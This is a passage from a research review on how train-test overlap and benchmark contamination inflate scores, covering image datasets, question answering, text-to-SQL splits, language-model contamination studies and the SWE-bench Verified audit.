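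The ranking of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100 after the cleaning. On CIFAR-10, two networks swapped places, but their scores differed by one image out of 10,000 before the cleaning and by five after it.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) replaced whole test sets instead of only the duplicates. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. ResNet-110 got 14.8% of the new CIFAR-10 images wrong, close to its error on Barz and Denzler's replacements.

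It would be easy to read these falls as the price of memorised duplicates, but they are far too large for that. Recht and colleagues made their own search and counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, more than twice as many as Barz and Denzler. Even so, for a network with 93% accuracy that gets every near-duplicate right,

$$0.93 = 0.92\,n + 0.08 \times 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 0.924$$

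so the near-duplicates account for 0.6 points of a fall of 8 or 9.

The choice of images seems to matter more than duplicates. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. The sets differed in how often annotators had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that annotators picked most often and 11.8 points lower on a set meant to match the original.

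The order of the models barely changed on the new test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original test sets, yet the later, better models lost the least accuracy on new images. They should have lost the most if this selection had produced most of the progress.

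The new CIFAR-10 set has no near-duplicates of the old images, so the networks' original ranking can't have depended on them. Duplicates could still affect a ranking elsewhere, because nearly every network Recht and colleagues tested was 99% to 100% accurate on the near-duplicates, which means the networks benefited about equally.

Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might generalise just as well as a larger one but go unpublished because it failed to memorise the duplicates. On CIFAR-100, a network that generalised as well as ResNet-110 but had not memorised the duplicates would have scored about 2.3 points lower, which is more than the 1.9 points between the first and fourth of their six networks. Comparing published networks can't show how often this happened.

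### Image collections with more duplicates

Later searches have mostly found small shares of duplicates in standard image collections. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which trained networks on some 300 million images, reports that deleting near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found shared images in all seven collections it examined, but identical ones generally made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones at most 7%. For a network that is 80% accurate on new images, a 7% share of duplicates can raise measured accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

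Repeated images are far more common among product photographs from online shops. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a random split of scraped product photographs left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. A network was 43.8% accurate on these images and 28.7% on the rest, so $s\,b$ was about 9 points. The benefit per repeated image, 15 points, was smaller than for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, but about seven times as many images had a copy. Some of the 15 points may reflect easier products among the repeated images.

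Removing duplicates usually also shrinks the training set, which complicated Dietrich's comparison of drug splits too. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) separates the effect of duplicates from the effect of training set size for classifiers that read malicious software as images. When the test set was clean, adding duplicates of training images did not bring accuracy back towards its original level. The lost accuracy therefore came from test images with a copy in training, not from having fewer training images. On one collection, the drop was only 1.30 points, smaller than its margin of ±1.44.

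### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found much higher shares in three sets of general-knowledge questions. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also occurred in training. They also checked 1,000 test questions from each set by hand and found that 28% to 34% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer. Most of these differed from the original by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

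The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the sets, Natural Questions. The first three systems look up passages in Wikipedia, and T5 and BART answer from what they learned in training. The "nearest question" system only finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
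| FID | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

BART, a neural network with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, did no better overall than a system that can only repeat answers from the training data. It correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions whose answers did not appear in training. The drops in score from left to right overstate memorisation somewhat, because common answers such as countries and famous people tend to appear in training, which leaves rarer and probably harder answers for the last column.

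The five trained systems rank in the same order in the first and last columns, but the gaps between them differ. T5 scores 15 points below FID overall and 25 points below it on new answers. On WebQuestions, another of the sets, the order of RAG, T5 and DPR reverses. RAG scores 45.5% overall, ahead of T5 (44.7%) and DPR (42.4%), but on new answers it scores 21.1%, behind T5 (22.0%) and DPR (22.2%). Fewer than 900 questions have new answers, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

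### Shared sentences and shared situations

The AIMed dataset has an overlap much like that of a crossed test set. Systems must decide whether a sentence describes an interaction between two marked proteins, and a sentence that names several proteins can appear several times, each time with a different pair marked. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, compared a random split with one that kept all the material from each document on the same side. Three systems had F1 scores of 77.9, 71.7 and 69.9 on the random split, and 64.4, 58.7 and 56.1 on the document split. The random split inflated all three scores by 13 to 14 points but did not change the systems' ranking.

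For four other tasks, Elangovan and colleagues kept the usual split and ranked the test items by how many words they shared with the closest training item. F1 for finding gene names rose from 75.4 in the least similar quarter to 85.9 in the most similar, and F1 for finding chemical names rose from 91.3 to 97.3. Accuracy in judging whether film reviews were favourable barely changed, from 92.8% to 92.9%, but counting shared words measures similarity poorly for that task. It rates "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match, though their correct answers are opposite. The rises for the other tasks don't prove that overlap raised scores either, since text that resembles the training data may just be more typical and easier.

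A third kind of overlap is between test items and the general text on which a language model is first trained. Winograd problems ask what a pronoun refers to, as in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of two models, BERT and RoBERTa, for sentences in which a problem's two verb phrases appear close together. On each of three test sets, both models scored higher on problems with a match than on those without, by 2 to 10 points. The paper reports these six differences as statistically significant, but an ordinary chi-squared test on the published counts gives a p-value above 0.05 for each. Since all six are in the same direction, a modest effect is likely, though the researchers warn that the matched problems may just be easier.

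Exact copies did not seem to help. RoBERTa scored 2.6 points lower on the original Winograd problems with the closest matches, many of them verbatim copies, than on the rest. A copy of the sentence about the man and his son doesn't resolve the ambiguous "he", but "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" makes clear who was heavy. A filter that removed only verbatim copies would therefore remove harmless overlap and miss the kind that helps a model. *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases a later set of these problems, cites a finding that only 1.1% of that set's validation items appear online, and calls the effect on scores unknown. Copies that rare could add at most about a point, but Emami and colleagues had found looser matches in RoBERTa's training text for 25% of the validation items.

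### Questions built from reusable database queries

Text-to-SQL systems translate an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their test sets reuse components heavily. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues built one such set, Advising, for *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018). They started with questions that university students might ask about courses, then collected paraphrases and swapped in random courses, departments and instructors. "For next semester, who is teaching EECS 123?" could become "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" The resulting 4,570 questions need only 211 different queries, if queries that differ only in such names count as the same.

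The usual way to divide these sets, the question split, treats each question and its query as one item, so the same query can appear in both training and test data. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed a query split. They replaced every name in a query with a variable, so that the queries for "what states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" became one template. They put all questions that share a template on the same side of the split, which makes it a component-level split with the query template as the component.

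To find out how far a system could get on the question split without composing any SQL, they built a small neural network that only picks a template from the training data and marks the words in the question that belong in its slots. For the question about MATH 456, it has to choose the template for who teaches a course in a given term, then insert the course. It can't produce a template that isn't in the training data, so it must score zero on the query split.

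The table compares this template-filler with a more flexible network that writes the query piece by piece and can copy words from the question. The second column gives the accuracy of an idealised template-filler that always picks the right template if the training data contains it and fills every slot correctly. Its accuracy is therefore the share of test questions whose template also occurs in the training data. All figures except the number of questions per template are percentages.

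| Dataset | Template also in training | Questions per template | Template-filler, question split | Copying network, question split | Copying network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 100 | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 100 | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (publications) | 84 | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 78 | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| ATIS (flights) | 69 | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
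| IMDB (films) | 47 | 1.5 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 25 | 1.2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Academic (publications) | 11 | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, the template-filler beat all five of the other systems under the question split, though it can't write a single new query. On the next four sets it came within 14 points of the best. The copying network's loss under the query split closely follows the share of familiar templates. It lost 70 and 96 points where every template was familiar, 54 and 51 where about four in five were, and 7 where one in nine was. (IMDB and Yelp fit less well than they seem to, because a network that starts at 12% has little to lose.)

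The network's mistakes on Advising suggest that it was choosing from a list of existing templates, though new queries might also be harder to write. Of its 705 answers on the query split, 675 were templates from elsewhere in the dataset and wrong for the question. On ATIS, 162 of its 347 answers used a template found nowhere in the dataset. Many of these were also wrong, but a system can only get new queries right by producing new combinations, and the network got 32% right on ATIS. Training on only one question per template didn't help any system on the query split, so repetition in the training data did not cause the networks' failure to generalise.

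The query split also changed which system looked best. On GeoQuery, the copying network led under the question split with 71%, ahead of Iyer and colleagues' system with 66%. Under the query split, the copying network got 20%, behind Iyer and colleagues' system with 40% and two others. The paper's error breakdown instead shows the copying network with 56 correct answers out of 182, or 31%, which would still leave it behind Iyer and colleagues' system. But GeoQuery averages 3.6 questions per template, so those 182 questions come from only about 50 templates, and the nine-point gap between 31% and 40% could be chance.

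When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison with answers in a logical notation instead of SQL, however, splitting by query made little difference to another network. They attribute this to the notation staying closer to the wording of the question, which encourages a network to learn how the parts combine. But the notation also gives different formulas to questions with the same meaning, such as "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest". Equivalent questions could then land on opposite sides of the split, as they did in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments when the rule for equivalence was too strict.

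### How much novelty users bring

Researchers have since made the split stricter. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes splits that keep whole databases out of training. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also replaces table and column names with variables, because under the earlier rule, queries with the same structure could appear in both the training and test sets if they referred to different tables.

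*EHRSQL* (2023), a set of questions about hospital records, deliberately includes every question template in its training, validation and test sets and keeps only the paraphrases apart. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept this kind of test if the dataset covers everything that users will want to ask. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) offers some evidence that a dataset could meet that condition. In its sample of more than 20,000 questions on 376 database designs, 13% of the templates covered 90% of the queries. But the researchers generated those questions from the database designs, and real users' questions may be less predictable.

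Familiar queries in new wording can also be harder than new kinds of query. *GLARE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a model's behaviour by writing SQL. The system answered only 45.1% of 182 rephrased familiar queries correctly, but it got every case right for two kinds of SQL construction absent from its training. However, the system is narrow, and both new constructions recombined familiar pieces. Nandy's tests on combined requests showed a similar weakness to new wording, so a query split doesn't replace a test with new paraphrases.

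### When the order of systems changes

The difference between two systems' scores follows from the formula for one:

$$S_A - S_B = (n_A - n_B) + (s_A b_A - s_B b_B)$$

The first bracket is the lead that $A$ would have on new items. The second is the part that comes from overlap, and it can be zero even when both scores are badly inflated. It was close to zero on AIMed, where all three systems gained 13 to 14 points from the random split.

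T5 gained more than its competitors from repeated questions. On Natural Questions, its overall score was 19.5 points higher than its score on the questions that weren't repeats, while DPR's was 13.5 points higher. This cut DPR's lead by more than half, from 10.7 points on the other questions to 4.7 overall. DPR still scored higher because only about a third of the test questions were repeats. T5 would have scored higher if repeats had made up more than about 58% of the test.

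The share of test problems with a match in the training text can also differ between systems. RoBERTa's training text had a match for 252 of the 273 original Winograd problems, and BERT's had one for only 53. If overlap caused the whole difference in accuracy between matched and unmatched problems, it would have added 5.5 points to RoBERTa's score and 1.9 to BERT's. RoBERTa led by almost 20 points, so it would still have led without this 3.6-point advantage, but the same advantage would change which system came first in many closer comparisons.

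The imbalance is larger for programs that score image captions by predicting human ratings. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found that the training data of two such programs, Pearl and Rigel, contain 68.4% of the samples (32% of the image-caption pairs) in the test set of a competitor, Polos. The copies nearly always have the same human ratings, which the programs have to predict. Polos's training data contain 43.3% of the samples in the test set that goes with Pearl and Rigel's data. Neither test set gives a fair comparison, but two older ones, both based on the Flickr8k collection, share nothing with any of the training data.

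A comparison of agent defences can favour one method just as much. Zhu and Yang's defence was trained on AgentDojo pairs and Peng and colleagues' was not, so if the two were compared on AgentDojo, only Zhu and Yang's could benefit from familiar goals.

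## Whether contamination explains language models' benchmark gains

Researchers could count the duplicates in CIFAR because it comes with its own training set. Large language models have no such clear division between training and test data, because their developers collect text from across the web, where people post test questions, discuss the answers and write similar questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that these collections have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, and that some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Scores on reasoning and programming benchmarks also rose quickly in those years. Contamination could explain part of this rise if larger collections contain more of the test material.

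### How filters search for copies

Developers usually try to delete test questions from the training data by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The filter discards any training passage that shares such a run with the test set. MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". Its ten words contain three runs of eight, and changing "function" to "program" breaks all three. The rewording "Turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat list" shares no two consecutive words with the original. A filter that looked for shorter runs would catch more rewordings, but it would also discard harmless text, because phrases like "write a function to" appear in many programming lessons.

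Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found that the detection methods of the time missed simple variations of test questions. If such variations stayed in the training data, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could easily overfit the test and score very high. The researchers also built a detector based on a language model, which found previously unknown overlap in real datasets.

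*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), on training models to solve maths problems, acknowledges the same weakness. Its string matching could not guarantee that every MATH benchmark problem was removed from the training data, because people post reworded versions online. The paper argues that any contamination would have raised the scores of all its methods about equally and left their order mostly intact. That is reasonable for methods that share their training data, but the argument doesn't apply to comparisons between older and newer models, whose training data differ.

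### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 training data

Few developers publish their training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, whose developers do. They searched 1% of the text used for its initial training and all of the data used for later fine-tuning. For each programming task, they used a Gemini model to check whether the training passages with the highest cosine similarity to the task were semantic duplicates of it.

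| Benchmark | Test items | Items with a duplicate in training | Type of duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (simple Python exercises) | 257 | 100% | Semantic |
| CodeForces (competitive programming) | 468 | 76% | Semantic |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 1,000 | at least 49.5% | Exact |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 250 | none found | – |

The first version of the paper gave 78% for CodeForces. The latest version also gives 70% for ZebraLogic in one place, but that figure applies only to puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger.

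The CodeForces figure depends on how far the researchers searched, and is 28% if they check only the closest passage for each problem. They would probably have found more duplicates in the other 99% of the initial training text. But their definition of a duplicate is broad and can include a passage that covers only part of a test problem. The duplicate they show for the list-flattening task is an ordinary function that many programmers must have written without ever seeing MBPP. For exercises this simple, a figure of 100% may be due more to how common they are in everyday code than to the test leaking.

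The ZebraLogic copies are a more ordinary leak, in the data for the last of three fine-tuning stages. Olmo 3 solved 18% of the puzzles after the first stage, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the second stage's data, so they attribute that rise to better reasoning and the final 4.5 points to the copies. But the third stage also included other training material, and nobody has repeated it without the copies, so they probably account for at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points gained after the first stage.

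### Gains on items the model had not practised

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies or reworked versions of half the items in a benchmark. Each came with a worked solution from a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5. They tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers. The ranges cover several ways of making semantic duplicates.

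| Benchmark and training | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
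| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy rose most on MuSR, by 22 points, and it rose just as much on the half of the test stories with no duplicates in the training data as on the half with duplicates. For the stories without duplicates, the training data contained only other stories from the same program. The gain therefore came almost entirely from training on stories of the same kind.

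The way MuSR was built may explain this. Each mystery has two suspects, and a program builds it from a logic tree with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. The researchers could change a suspicious fact without changing the solution. A model that learns to check the branches that matter and ignore the suspicious facts can therefore use the same method on the whole benchmark. In this report's terms, the method of construction is a component that all 250 stories share. By contrast, exact copies of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the practised half but only 2.4 on the other, as one would expect from memorised answers.

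Keeping part of a benchmark private can therefore fail to reveal contamination. On MuSR, this check would have shown scores of 87.9% and 87.3%, a gap too small to raise suspicion, although training had raised both by more than 20 points. Keeping some task–goal pairs in a crossed test set secret would have the same weakness.

### Leakage or learning

A model that gets better at new murder mysteries has learned something, but whether the gain also counts as leakage depends on the target population, as with any shared component. The improvement is genuine if a MuSR score is meant to describe stories from this program. If readers take the score as a measure of multi-step reasoning in general, it is too high unless the skill carries over to other problems.

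Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect "shallow generalization" because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, but they acknowledge that flat scores on imperfect controls are only weak evidence that nothing transferred. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, the benchmark they paired with MuSR, so that test may be too hard to show an improvement. They paired ZebraLogic with ARC Challenge, but practice on logic grids might not help with school science questions anyway. The closest match is between MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of short Python exercises, and there the gain did carry over. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the MBPP score itself.

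They also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. Among the 0.1% of training passages most similar to an MBPP item, 40% were semantic duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 passages. They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They kept one set of 10,000 ordinary training examples clean, and in another they replaced 500 examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 stories. The table shows how many points higher the contaminated models scored than the clean ones after ten passes through the data.

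| Model | Practised stories | Other stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

The difference is roughly the benefit of training on a version of the same story. The rest of the gain, about 10 or 11 points, came from training on other stories of the same kind. The first version of the paper reported a gain of around 15%. The Olmo result is the least convincing, because 6.4 of its 11.4 points on the other stories came from the clean model's score falling between the fifth and tenth passes.

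The rate of duplicates is realistic for each story but perhaps not for the benchmark as a whole. With 125 stories duplicated at once, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries. At the same rate per item, duplicates of all 257 MBPP items would make up about a tenth of Olmo 3's data, unless many passages match several exercises at once. That may well happen with simple Python functions, but each MuSR duplicate matches only one story. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from a modest supply of similar problems, but it doesn't establish how much of any published score came from them.

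### Tests that require written answers

Practice on MuSR improved accuracy on unfamiliar stories, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found no such benefit for maths. They trained small language models from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models that had not seen the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly full marks. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

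The gain disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Models scored between 0% and 0.04% on the altered problems, however many copies they had trained on. This is clear evidence of memorisation, but it is weak evidence about more capable models. The clean models couldn't solve MATH problems either, and the largest was only about a twentieth the size of Olmo-3-7B. A model that can already do some mathematics might learn more from the worked solutions.

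Reciting a written solution is harder than remembering the letter of a multiple-choice answer, because one wrong token can send the model off course. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, a model usually becomes more certain as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe its average uncertainty at token $t$ as $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$, where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each model. The chance of reproducing a solution of $T$ tokens is then

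$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If $E$ is above zero, the chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with its length. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of almost any length.

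Temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, has a large effect on memorised answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but by a factor of only about 2 in models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test data. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies.

Further training can make a contaminated model better at maths while lowering its benchmark score, because the model forgets test answers it had memorised. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's official training problems, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions. But in 14 of 17 conditions, they became better at predicting solutions to problems with changed numbers.

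Test material in the training data also doesn't necessarily raise the score. After training on a single copy of the test, almost all the models predicted the reference solutions better than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training text would allow, but the models' scores hardly changed. The researchers extrapolated that estimate from five small model sizes.

### Scores before and after the training cut-off

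When a model's training data are secret, researchers often compare its accuracy on questions published before its training cut-off, the date when its training text ends, with its accuracy on later ones. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, models did clearly worse on problems published after the cut-off. Many researchers have interpreted such drops as a sign that older problems leaked into the training data.

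In *Test of Time* (2025, presented at ACL 2026), Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that the fall in accuracy after a model's cut-off depends heavily on how a question is written. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions based on maths and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher for papers that came out after a model's cut-off.

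They also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the papers' abstracts. On an earlier collection of maths papers, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for papers from after the cut-off. On 400 of their own papers, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points, which could easily be chance with about 2,000 blanks.

Rewriting had a similar effect on other tests. When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on problems from after the cut-off. When questions about events recorded in Wikipedia were rewritten, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 5.0 points instead of 7.6, and GPT-4's rose by 2.8 points instead of falling by 1.0.

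The published 95% interval for the 2.2-point rise, 0.6 to 3.8, is probably too narrow. It treats 16 results (eight models in two fields) as independent, though all the models answered the same questions in each field. If later papers happened to produce easier questions, all the models' scores would rise together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have happened.

A fall after the cut-off can also occur without a leak, since a model can't know about events after its training text ends. The absence of a fall doesn't rule out a leak either. To show this, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper came first for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions but for only 7 of the 40 questions written by a model. The fill-in questions copy the abstract's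 wording, which by itself may make the paper look influential. Still, the researchers are right that dates need support from other evidence.

### Exposed problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real bug in public Python software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had trained on the solutions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The faulty tests lower scores, while training on the solutions would raise them.

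At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the task description, and the other seven had various faults. These flaws make models look worse than they are. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%, so faulty tests may explain much of the gap between the best score and 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

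To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the key condition in one fix after a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a task description and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The audit doesn't report the share of tasks affected.

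Exposure can help a model pass a faulty test. In one task, the tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the score, though it could also have helped on tasks with sound tests.

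OpenAI concludes that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects models' exposure to it. The audit supports the claim that exposure exists and can help, but it doesn't measure how much of the progress came from exposure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases of recall on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### How much of the gains contamination can explain

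The questions that Zhang and colleagues generated from recent papers are also evidence against contamination as a general explanation, because a model can't have trained on a paper that appeared after its cut-off. For each of four developers, the table shows how many points better a newer model did than an older one on the physics questions.

| Older and newer model | Gain on papers from before the cut-off | Gain on papers from after the cut-off |
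|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, o4-mini | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout | −0.8 | 1.3 |

On average, the newer models gained 4.3 points on the older papers and 5.4 on the later ones. If they had improved mainly because they were trained on these papers, the gain should have been smaller on the later ones. The comparison is flawed because newer models have later cut-offs, so the two scores in each pair cover different months, and because o4-mini both wrote the questions and graded the answers. But neither flaw seems large enough to explain Gemini's 12.5-point gain. Training on similar mathematics could still have helped, which would be the kind of learning seen with MuSR.

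Gains from a small amount of training can also extend to more tasks than MuSR's apparently did. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 recordings of another model working through long computer tasks. It improved on all 12 benchmarks they tried, including by about 14 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and by more than 11 points on two tests of other practical tasks. The original and fine-tuned models had the same initial training, so contamination at that stage can't easily explain the difference between them. Zou and colleagues also report removing benchmark material from their fine-tuning data. Some semantic duplicates may have survived, and the training tasks use Terminal-Bench's format, but neither would readily explain gains on all 12 benchmarks. However, the benchmarks are public,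 so these gains are weaker evidence than gains on private problems would be.

Contamination has no fixed maximum effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models whose MATH scores rose from almost zero to nearly full marks, but this required about 100 copies of the whole test, and rewording the problems immediately exposed the contamination. At the level of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues consider natural, semantic duplicates added 13 to 17 points on practised items and about 10 or 11 on others. That level could account for much of a 15-point rise on one benchmark, if the earlier model had not been trained on such material, but not for most of a 50-point rise.

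Contamination can most easily explain small recent gains on an old public benchmark. In the six months before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a difference of 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, so exposure could account for the whole rise. For exposure to explain most of the 80.9% score, models would have to have solved more than 200 tasks because of it, and the audit provides no evidence of exposure on that scale.
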